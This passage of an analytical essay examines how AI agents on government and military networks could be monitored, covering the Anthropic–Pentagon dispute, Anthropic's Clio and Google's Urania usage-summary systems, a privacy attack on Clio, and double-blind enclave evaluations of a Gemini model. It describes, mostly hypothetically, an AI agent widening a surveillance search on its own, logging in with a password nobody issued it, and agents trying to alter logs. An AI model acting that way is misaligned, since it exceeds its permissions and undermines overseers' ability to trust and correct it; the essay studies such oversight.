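The contracts show that company engineers work closely with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies big data and military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance and targeting. These engineers may learn far more than any classifier could detect. But a cleared engineer who discovers misuse cannot simply describe it to colleagues who lack clearance, let alone to a newspaper. Even with engineers working alongside the military, staff at OpenAI's headquarters could end up as poorly informed as those at Microsoft's apparently were about Unit 8200.

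### A faulty model and a customer who breaks the terms

A safeguard on a classified network may detect a model that acts outside its instructions, or a customer who uses the model in ways the contract forbids. Both companies talk about safeguards without distinguishing these two purposes.

Suppose an AI agent on a military network pulls a year of location data on two hundred Americans. If an analyst asked about one foreign suspect and the agent widened the search on its own, the model is at fault and the analyst would want to know. If the analyst asked for data on the two hundred Americans, the model followed instructions and the department may have broken its contract. A classifier that looks for searches on Americans would raise the same alert in both cases, and whoever received it would have to read the analyst's instruction to tell which had happened.

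Catching the analyst requires more information than catching the runaway agent. A monitor can catch the agent by comparing its search with a list of what it had permission to search, much as a list of issued passwords would have been enough in the invented ministry. To catch the analyst, someone has to establish who the two hundred people are, what legal basis the search had and what it was for, which is purpose information by definition. The wording that OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their agreement on 2 March makes this harder, because it forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, and no classifier can reliably infer an analyst's intention from a database query. The wording also leaves out the accident that worried Amodei, a model collecting more than anyone asked for, which only a monitor for faulty models would catch.

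Developers and customers sometimes disagree about what counts as a fault. When Claude refused to answer the health researchers' questions, both sides treated it as a problem to fix. If Claude had refused to build a surveillance list, Anthropic might have called the refusal a safeguard, while the Pentagon might have called it a malfunction, possibly a dangerous one. Safety telemetry is based on the assumption that the operator and developer intend the same thing, so any list of reportable anomalies would have to start with events that both sides regard as faults, such as stolen passwords or altered logs.

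The dispute only partly supports the expectation that a government would accept monitoring for faulty models but refuse monitoring for its own breaches. The Pentagon was content to run a monitor on Claude Gov whose results never reached Anthropic, and it tests every new model itself, so it does not object to looking for faults. But it also accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions for about two years. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it then agreed to let a supplier run classifiers meant to detect the Pentagon's own violations. Hegseth and Michael most consistently attacked a supplier's power to say no. They had little reason to complain about Anthropic watching them, since Anthropic could not do so.

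The OpenAI agreement may be a smaller concession than it looks, though, because the March wording bars intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from using OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The classifiers therefore do not run at the agencies whose ordinary work is surveillance.

A wary government might also reject even the first kind of monitoring if the reports went outside the government. Michael's memo warned of "backdoors" in a model made by a "hostile party". A monitor that sends messages from a classified network to the developer would look very much like a backdoor to an official who sees the developer that way, even if the messages were harmless. An interior ministry that buys its model from a foreign company would have stronger grounds for suspicion than the Pentagon had. It might accept alerts that only it receives, which would help it find faults but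 leave the developer and everyone else uninformed. The proposal to seal a monitor inside a government's own data centre tries to overcome this objection by making the outgoing message small and checkable.

### Safety as a pretext

Michael Gregory has argued in The Conversation that governments can use AI safety rules to coerce companies. The Anthropic dispute gives this argument a good deal of support. Emil Michael's memo cited drift, hidden biases and the difficulty of seeing inside a "black box", all real problems that AI safety researchers study, as grounds for excluding a company that had declined a contract term. But the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and its remaining case against Anthropic in particular was that it didn't trust the company. The memo came after Hegseth had announced the designation, and Lin concluded that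 the memo's reasons appeared to be a pretext.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that after the appeals court's decision, the government could use a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Anthropic similarly warned in its request for a rehearing that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

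The government's case is stronger than the rhetoric of February suggests. An army cannot rely on software that may refuse an order under fire, and according to Steptoe the majority found the fear of lost lives reasonable. Hegseth's objection to unelected executives also has merit, for the same reason that critics worried about Microsoft deciding which intelligence programmes are legitimate. But a government with that worry can buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Refusing to buy an unreliable product protects soldiers, but the government's own lawyers conceded that the statute gave no basis for also forbidding every military contractor to trade with its maker, even on unrelated work.

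A monitor's design may need to protect its developer too. A government that dislikes what a monitor reports could declare it a security risk and expel the company that made it. A repressive government could also require, in the name of safety, that every AI model in the country carry a monitor that reports to the interior ministry. These monitors might catch some stolen passwords, but they would also give the ministry a record of what every newspaper and opposition party asks its AI models.

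### Leaving accountability to courts and legislatures

If the developer cannot see the misuse, and perhaps should not judge it, the obvious alternative is oversight by a country's own institutions. OpenAI's August 2026 initiative for democratic oversight bodies is an example of this approach. A legislative committee or an inspector with clearance can read the instruction as well as the alert, so nobody has to remove the purpose from the log. Such a body can also question the analyst under oath, and it has a public mandate that no company has. The developer could then limit itself to repairing faulty models, and the log could sensibly be split so that the company receives only the telemetry while the overseer receives the full record.

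American institutions provided some checks on the government in the Anthropic case. The lawsuit put the government's reasons on a public docket, where a judge compared them with its conduct and found them inadequate. A freedom of information suit led to the release of the contracts. Other checks worked less well. The law requires the defence secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered before a designation like the one Lin reviewed. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress apparently did not ask for more. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation and was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The courts were ruling on a contract dispute and a punishment, so they had no occasion to examine whether the military had ever used Claude to watch Americans.

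All of these checks depend on people who can defy the government and keep their jobs. Lin ruled against the president and remained a judge. In the invented ministry's country, the judge may owe her job to the ruling party, and the chair of the oversight committee may be the minister's former deputy. The forty petitioners don't know that the files exist, so they have nothing to sue over, and a lawyer who took their case could be added to the files. Such an overseer would not help them even with complete access to the logs, and could harm them, because the developer would cite the committee's approval as proof of oversight.

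The phrase "all lawful purposes" also loses its value as a safeguard there. In the United States, it refers to a constitution and surveillance statutes that courts sometimes enforce against the government. A state that makes signing the petition a crime can lawfully draft its forty files. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if those rules are later loosened. In the extract it published, only the Pentagon's weapons directive has a date that fixes which version applies, and the surveillance laws are cited only by name. Even a contract that did freeze the law would not protect the petitioners if the law was already repressive when the parties signed.

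Domestic oversight can still be useful in such states. China's central government, for example, used automatic air monitors to check on its own local officials when it wanted the truth from them. A ruler might likewise want an inspector who reports that the interior ministry's AI agent has been stealing passwords, or that a provincial police chief has been using it to spy on rivals. But the inspector is no help when the abuse is the ruler's own policy. The Moscow activist Nikolay Glukhin had to go to a court outside Russia to get a ruling against that kind of abuse.

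## Clio, a system that summarises use without showing conversations

A developer whose model runs on a classified network might learn something useful from a summary of thousands of sessions without seeing any of them. Anthropic's Clio software writes such summaries. Anthropic built it to study its public chatbot, not government customers, but the method is well documented and outsiders have tested it.

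Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced the system in *Clio* (December 2024). The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic held millions of conversations that could show what people used Claude for, but having staff read them would have invaded users' privacy, and there were far too many to read.

### From a conversation to a group description

Clio works through a batch of conversations in five steps:

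1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns.
2. A second program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into groups.
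3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group, compares them with answers from neighbouring groups, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
5. A model rates each remaining description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio discards those that score 1 or 2.

Analysts then browse titles such as "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so a developer could afford to run Clio routinely.

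To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94 per cent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. They attribute part of the drop to the test, because Claude was reluctant to write convincing harmful examples and some topics overlapped.

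The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. About 10 per cent of the raw text contained private information, and after the first step about 1.5 per cent of the summaries still did. None of the final group descriptions scored below 4 for privacy. An AI auditor did the scoring, so these results depend on its accuracy. It had classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly. However, Anthropic had made the bad examples by inserting invented private details into clean descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to spot.

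### What Clio found, and what Anthropic switched off to find it

Clio has revealed misuse that no single conversation would show. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they showed a network of automated accounts producing spam. In another, a set of accounts used the same complicated prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and in a third, people were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

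Clio's summaries were only the first stage of these investigations. When a group looked suspicious, authorised staff read the conversations in it. For safety work, Anthropic also turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, two of the protections that the privacy test measured, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts the results to a small number of staff. This is a sensible precaution for a company policing its own service, but a ministry would have to trust those staff.

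Even in this form, Clio is poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it looks for patterns across many conversations and would not help to identify a single case of extreme misuse. It would miss, for example, an AI agent that steals a password once a month.

### Use and criticism since 2024

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic went on to use Clio for research on students, health and the economy. In August 2026 Anthropic, which had by then renamed the system Anthropic Insights, reported on a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies through it. According to an appendix from Anthropic, Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 chatbot conversations, and METR studied about the same number of programming sessions. Anthropic's staff reviewed every group description before sharing it,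 and the pilot excluded business customers. A government agency would normally be a business customer, so the pilot provides little evidence of how the method would work on government use.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio that they had built, using a mix of artificial medical conversations and real public ones. The attacker knew a few facts about a patient, could add conversations to the pool, and tried to learn the patient's medical history from the published descriptions. With one family of models, the attack recovered the history from up to 65 per cent of the medical chats and was almost never wrong when it made a claim. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, it succeeded in 17 per cent. In a pool of 100,000 conversations, the figure for Claude fell to 2 per cent, even though the attacker knew more about each patient. Real patients in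 that 2 per cent would still have had their medical history exposed.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's final privacy check, the auditor, 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. It gave the top score to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names and only common medical details.

Anthropic had commissioned an outside audit for the 2026 pilot, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who both sees the published results and adds conversations to the pool. Both findings can be true, because the auditors tested a narrower threat and Annamalai and colleagues never attacked the live system.

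### Differential privacy and Google's Urania

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, and nobody can prove they always will. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Suppose a clinic publishes its number of HIV patients every week, and the number rises from 41 to 42 in the week a man's neighbour sees him register. The neighbour now knows his diagnosis. With differential privacy, the clinic adds a small random number to each count before publishing it. The neighbour then cannot tell whether a rise came from the man or from chance, but a health official can still see that the clinic has about 40 patients.

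The formal definition compares two sets of data, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one record is missing from one of them. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible published results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting such a result from the first set of data, and the right side is the highest that probability can be, given the probability from the second set. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. Leaving δ aside, adding or removing one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and about 148 times as likely when ε is 5. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and no instruction to a language model can provide it.

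*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) brought this guarantee to summaries of chatbot use. The system, built at Google, begins like Clio by summarising each conversation and grouping similar ones, but it adds noise to the grouping and to the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. That model never sees a conversation, so it cannot leak one, whatever it writes.

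The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and counted how many topics it captured from the output of a simplified Clio, which they wrote themselves because Anthropic has not released Clio's code. With the noise turned off, Urania captured 91 per cent of the topics. At the weakest privacy setting it captured 72 per cent, and at the strongest only 8 per cent, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting was not very strict, because the values of ε for its separate stages add up to 5. At the weakest they add up to 17, which allows a ratio of about 24 million and so guarantees very little privacy.

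The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge chose Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would have noticed the lost detail.

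Urania resisted the attack better than Clio did. At an ε of 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attacker's confident claims were correct, compared with all of them against Clio. At an ε of 50, the protection was much weaker. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote the papers on both Urania and the attack, so he had an interest in the comparison, but one would expect this result from the mathematics.

Google has since used Urania on real requests to its image generator, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer private method against Urania as a baseline. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a user who asks about the same illness thirty times gets much less protection than one who asks once.

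### A ministry in which everyone is anonymous

Both systems protect people by hiding each person's activity among that of many others. But a ministry is a single customer, and what it needs to keep secret may be the overall pattern of its users' activity.

Suppose the interior ministry from the earlier example lets the developer of its AI agent run Clio on a month of traffic, which contains 12,000 sessions between officials and the agent. In 400 sessions, 60 officials ask for files on people who signed petitions. In three sessions, the agent logs in with a password that nobody issued to it. Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 sessions.

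| Step | The 400 petition sessions | The three stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise each session | "The user asked for background files on people who signed a petition" | The summary gives the official's request and omits the login |
| Group similar sessions | One large group | Scattered among ordinary requests |
| Describe each group | "Compile background files on petition signatories from police, travel and tax records" | No description mentions them |
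| Drop small groups | The group stays | Three sessions would be too few even in a group of their own |
| Check privacy | Passes, because it names nobody | Nothing to check |

The developer cannot identify any official or petitioner from this output. But it knows whose traffic it is reading, so it learns that the ministry is compiling files on dissidents and not that the agent steals passwords. This is the worst result for a government that would accept safety monitoring only if its purposes stayed secret, because the summaries reveal the purpose and miss the safety problem.

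Stricter privacy checks of the same kind would not fix this, because deleting the words "interior ministry" does not help when the recipient already knows who the customer is. Clio's rules already treat details that identify a small business or other organisation as private, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises to protect customer confidentiality as well as individual privacy. Anthropic also instructs the model to describe harmful or sensitive topics specifically, because vague titles would be useless for catching abuse. The spam network shows that Clio is good at noticing many accounts doing the same thing, and a government operation looks like that too.

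Differential privacy has the same gap. Removing one petition session changes the size of the group from 400 to 399, and noise of one or two sessions is enough to hide that change, but the group remains visible. Hiding the whole operation would take about 400 times as much noise, because the noise would have to cover all 400 sessions together. With that much noise, the developer could no longer tell three stolen passwords from none.

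Urania's keyword list would partly solve this problem, because the ministry could inspect the list in advance and remove "petition". The description might then read "Public records and document preparation". But the ministry would have to anticipate every revealing word, and even without "petition", a combination such as "travel", "police" and "background check" could reveal the operation. A list limited to words for faults would be much safer, but the output would then hardly summarise use and would be close to a fixed-format report.

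A developer could instead add a sixth step to Clio that deletes any description revealing a customer's purpose. This is probably feasible, since models already classify text by topic. But the software would have to recognise a list of dissidents in order to delete it, so the developer would be using a tool that can detect repression to hide it.

The petitioners have the opposite interest. An unaltered Clio would let the developer learn about the operation without learning their names, which is better for them than a full log or no report at all. It would suit a human rights monitor for the same reason, but a ministry with something to hide would refuse it.

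Asking a different question in the first step would help with the faults. Clio's users can choose the question, so they could ask whether the agent used a password not issued to it and count the cases where it did. The count would be three, which Clio would suppress because it is below the minimum group size. In its own safety work, Anthropic removes the minimum and lets staff open the conversations, but the ministry's conversations contain the petition, which staff could then read.

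### Pooling several governments' traffic

If Clio's descriptions reveal a ministry's purpose because they cover only that customer, several governments could pool their traffic. Suppose twenty governments with similar traffic send it to one Clio system, which describes all 240,000 sessions together. The description about petition signatories would still appear, but it would no longer be linked to a named customer.

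How much pooling hides depends on the other members. If newspapers have reported a banned petition in only one of the twenty countries, a recipient of the summary can guess whose officials are compiling the files. If all twenty governments compile such files, the summary exposes all of them. A government that does not compile them would gain little by joining and would come under suspicion for what the others do. The pool might therefore attract mainly governments with something to hide, which would make membership a reason for suspicion.

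The effect on finding faults depends on where a fault comes from. If the model itself tends to steal passwords, each government might see three cases a month, too few to reach the developer. Twenty governments would together see sixty, enough to pass the minimum of 50 if Clio were set to check for passwords. The developer could then repair the model for everyone without knowing whose agents had misbehaved.

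Pooling would make a fault specific to one ministry harder to find. If the agent steals passwords only because that ministry left a clerk's login in an old document, the pool would contain three cases in 240,000 sessions instead of in 12,000. Even if someone noticed them, the developer could only warn all twenty governments and ask each to search its own logs.

Pooling would also create a risk that a single customer does not face. The attack on Clio requires someone who can add text to the pool and read the results. Every member government could add text, so if the members also received the summaries, one intelligence service could use the pool to spy on another. The organisation running the pool would also hold the raw sessions of twenty governments on its computers before Clio summarised them.

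## A double-blind test of a Gemini model inside a secure enclave

Someone has to hold the raw conversations before Clio or Urania can summarise them. A secure enclave might remove that need by processing the conversations where the computer's owner cannot see them. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside organisations had tested one of its Gemini models inside such an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google could not see the test prompts, and the testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers a rival would need to copy it. A ministry and the developer of its AI agent have similar secrets to keep from each other, namely the ministry's instructions and the developer's weights.

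### How an enclave works

Someone who rents a computer in a data centre normally has to trust its owner not to read their data while the computer works on it. They also have to trust the owner not to run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enclave guards against both risks.

Encryption deals with the first danger. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave holds in memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key. A technician who removed the memory would be unable to read it.

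Preventing the owner from swapping the program takes more steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, it *measures* its software by computing a hash, a number that serves as a fingerprint because changing even one character of the software changes it. Each layer measures the next before starting it, from the basic firmware up to the application.
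3. The chip signs the measurements. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The customer works out what the measurements should be. This requires *reproducible builds*, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. Without them, the customer would know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares every measurement with the expected one. The attestation must also include a random number that the customer has just sent, so that the owner cannot reuse an old one. Only if everything matches does the customer send any data, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

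The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them, and if the manufacturer leaked its keys, every attestation would be worthless. Trask and colleagues therefore claim only that the owner and the manufacturer would have to collude to cheat the customer.

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. A program that copies its data to a stranger can still have an accurate attestation. The attestation also covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review that found 28 flaws, eight of them serious, in an enclave system already built for a mass-market product. The flaws included settings that the system loaded after the measurement and that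 an insider could have used to insert malicious code.

### Two millionaires and one answer

The enclave described so far protects one customer from the computer's owner, but a double-blind test has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a bank balance.

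Anna and Ben agree on a short program that takes their two balances, outputs the name of whoever has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program. Both check the attestation, enter their balances and read the answer. If Anna has 4 million and Ben has 7 million, the answer is "Ben". Anna learns only what that answer implies, which is that Ben has more than 4 million.

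The program has to shut down because repeated answers would reveal Ben's balance. If Anna could keep running it with different figures, she could enter 8 million, then 6 million, and keep halving the range. Once she knew that Ben had between 7 and 8 million, she could find his balance to the dollar in 20 more runs. Two parties who share an enclave therefore have to agree on both how many times the program can run and what it may reveal.

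The enclave also cannot verify that either of them entered a true balance. It guarantees which program runs, but the accuracy of the inputs depends on the honesty of the people who supply them. In a test of an AI model, the developer could therefore upload a better-behaved model than the one it sells.

Testing a model is harder than comparing balances because the programs may be secret too. Google does not want outsiders to read all the code that runs Gemini, but a tester who cannot read it cannot rule out that it copies the prompts and sends them to Google. Trask and colleagues propose keeping such code hidden but restricting what it can do. Even a secret program consists of small operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The enclave would let the hidden code use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The tester would then know, without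 reading the code, that it could not leak the prompts.

### The Gemini pilot

Testers want to keep their prompts secret because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had trained on test questions. Normally a tester sends prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, and relies on a promise not to store them. The developer could instead give the tester the model's weights, but very few developers will do that.

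Five organisations took part in the pilot. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, and OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that handles uploads and approvals. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI, ran the first test with prompts from MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks. No model had processed these prompts before. They came from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

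The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. The method requires both sides to approve each stage:

1. The developer prepares the model, the tester prepares the prompts, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
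3. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model or the prompts to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret material.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

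In the first test, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff assess them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

The paper describes a procedure and publishes no test scores, so it does not indicate whether Gemini behaved safely. Staff of all five organisations that took part wrote the paper.

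### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the method in three respects. First, Google could not run Gemini using only operations from open-source software, because rewriting the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, and no agreed list restricted the parts it could not see. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.

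Second, outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outside reviewers have validated the build process. But that process uses private signing keys, so nobody else can compile an identical file and compare the hashes.

Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and the cloud, and it was the party from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. The method is meant to let a tester check a host it doesn't trust without relying on the host's word, but in this pilot AVERI partly had to rely on Google's word.

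Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and the arrangement protected them better than a promise not to store them would have. If the prompts had leaked, MLCommons would have lost a replaceable part of a benchmark. A ministry has far more to lose if its instructions leak, so it would have good reason to reject the uninspected code that AVERI accepted.

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, but they take this figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave hosting, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the overhead. They also report a test in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, added tools to record a very large model's internal activity while it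 ran. With these tools, the enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent. Most of the delay arose because the tools required many more messages between the main processor and the AI chip, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. A monitor that reads only text would avoid this delay, but one that examines the model's internal activity for signs of deception might not.

### Two earlier experiments

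*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial of the procedure that OpenMined had run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used only public material. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, and NVIDIA and Microsoft verified the attestation.

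With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People talking and checking took up about 96 per cent of that time. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and deliver the results. The 2026 paper likewise identifies legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of computing cost.

Beers and Toner (2025) describe the same pilot from outside in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They say the evaluation took under two hours, so they may have timed a different part of it. They also say that Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its data, and that either side could refuse any computation. In every use of OpenMined's system until then, the owner of the model or data had kept the right to refuse a researcher's question. Beers and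 Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a prototype from the University of Cambridge, addresses the risk that a developer submits one model for testing and sells another. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and the statement goes into a public register. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the one in the register and runs only if they match.

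To measure what this costs, Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks through Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave could not use an AI chip, so they compressed the model to fit on an ordinary processor. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a similar processor without one. On an AI chip without an enclave, the uncompressed model cost $0.12, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. It was also about 110 times slower.

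Most of that penalty came from doing without an AI chip, so the figures are a poor guide to a system like the one Google used. Compression also lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions, from 58.9 per cent correct to 51.4 per cent in the enclave. Anyone who relies on a test of a compressed model has to assume that the full version behaves similarly.

| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits | Gemini pilot |
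|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Llama 3.1, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret weights |
| Test material | Five public rows | 1,500 public prompts | Two private sets of prompts |
| Chip in the enclave | NVIDIA H100 | Ordinary processor | NVIDIA H100 |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Published measurements | Time taken | Cost, speed and scores | None |

Only the Gemini pilot protected real secrets on both sides, and it is also the one with no published measurements.

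### What a government could do with such a test

The method would transfer most easily to a government that wants to test a foreign model before using it. Singapore's institute has done something similar by testing an American company's model with prompts that the company never saw. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be useful for sensitive tests by government bodies. In the US, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces joint research on testing AI while keeping data, models or benchmarks confidential, and lists national security among the possible reasons for secrecy. The agreement does not commit any agency to letting outsiders test the systems it uses.

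The invented interior ministry could use the same method. It could upload 500 old requests for files on petitioners, run the developer's agent on them in an enclave with copies of the ministry's databases, and count how often the agent used a password that nobody had issued to it. The ministry could then find the fault before it caused any damage, without revealing anything about the petitioners to the developer.

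But the ministry could also count how often the agent refused to compile a file, and then buy whichever company's model refused least. If it ran this test through an ordinary account, the developer could read the requests and close the account, as OpenAI did after a user sought help with a system for tracking Uyghur travellers. A double-blind test would prevent this because the developer could not see the prompts. The developer could still refuse to take part, but it would have to decide based on who the customer is.

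Safety telemetry would also have to send the results in the opposite direction, to the developer. AVERI could safely read the answers in full because it owned the secret prompts. A developer that received the ministry agent's full answers would be reading the files on the petitioners, so the enclave would have to send it something much smaller, such as the number of stolen passwords. This is technically possible because PySyft lets the two sides choose who receives the result, but neither pilot tried it.

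The ministry would probably have to approve the program that does the counting. This may be fairly easy if the program compares logins with a list of issued passwords, since it could be short enough for the ministry's engineers to read in full. A monitor that uses a language model to judge whether the agent is behaving suspiciously would be far harder to approve, because nobody can predict from the model's weights what it will report. Even after reading every line of code around the model, the ministry could still worry that the reports might reveal something about the petition.

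A signed record could make the ministry's leaked secrets harder to deny. In the Cambridge design, a user can receive a statement that links a prompt to the model's answer, and can later show it to a regulator as proof that an audit missed something. Officials can dismiss a leaked list of petitioners as a forgery, but that would be much harder if a clerk also leaked a statement, signed by the chip, that the ministry's agent had produced the list. A ministry would therefore want attestations that cover the monitor's software and its reports but never an individual prompt.

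### From a single test to a system in use

A test can miss faults that appear only in daily work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that evaluations often fail to predict how AI systems behave in the real world. The ministry's agent stole a password because it found one in an old document. AVERI's prompts could not have revealed that, and the ministry's own test would have missed it if the copied databases had left out the document. To find such faults reliably, monitors would have to watch the agent at work and be sure that no other agent is running unwatched. None of the three experiments attempted this.

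Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might also catch a model that tampers with its surroundings, because the hash would stop matching and the system would halt. That would be useful because the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter logs. But they also warn that an administrator who could log in to an enclave might change the code after the chip had signed the measurements. A model that found a similar way in might do the same, so someone would have to build a system that keeps measuring the software while it runs.

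None of the experiments involved a host who was trying to cheat. Google and Microsoft ran their machines for partners they wanted to impress, and they had little to gain from spying on a benchmark. A ministry that kept the enclave in its own building would have physical access to the machine, plenty of time and a strong motive. It could also use its one special power as host and switch the enclave off before an embarrassing result came out. The developer would know only that no result had arrived, and could not tell a deliberate shutdown from a power cut.

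The developer and the ministry would also disagree about which chips to use. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon, which made the secure hardware in these experiments, are all American companies, so a ministry that fears American intelligence would be relying on American manufacturers to keep its secrets. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the same test could run on several manufacturers' chips, so that each side could rely on the attestation it trusted. For example, an American chip and a Chinese one could both check the ministry's agent. The result would be more credible, but the secrets would be less safe, because a flaw in either chip would be enough to expose them. The ministry would want a single chip made in its own country, although the developer would probably want two.

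## A sealed monitor in a government's own data centre

A test inside an enclave ends when the result comes out, but a monitor meant to catch the interior ministry's AI agent stealing a password has to run for as long as the agent does, in a building that the ministry owns and guards. Nobody seems to have built such a system for a government, but three recent papers describe most of the parts.

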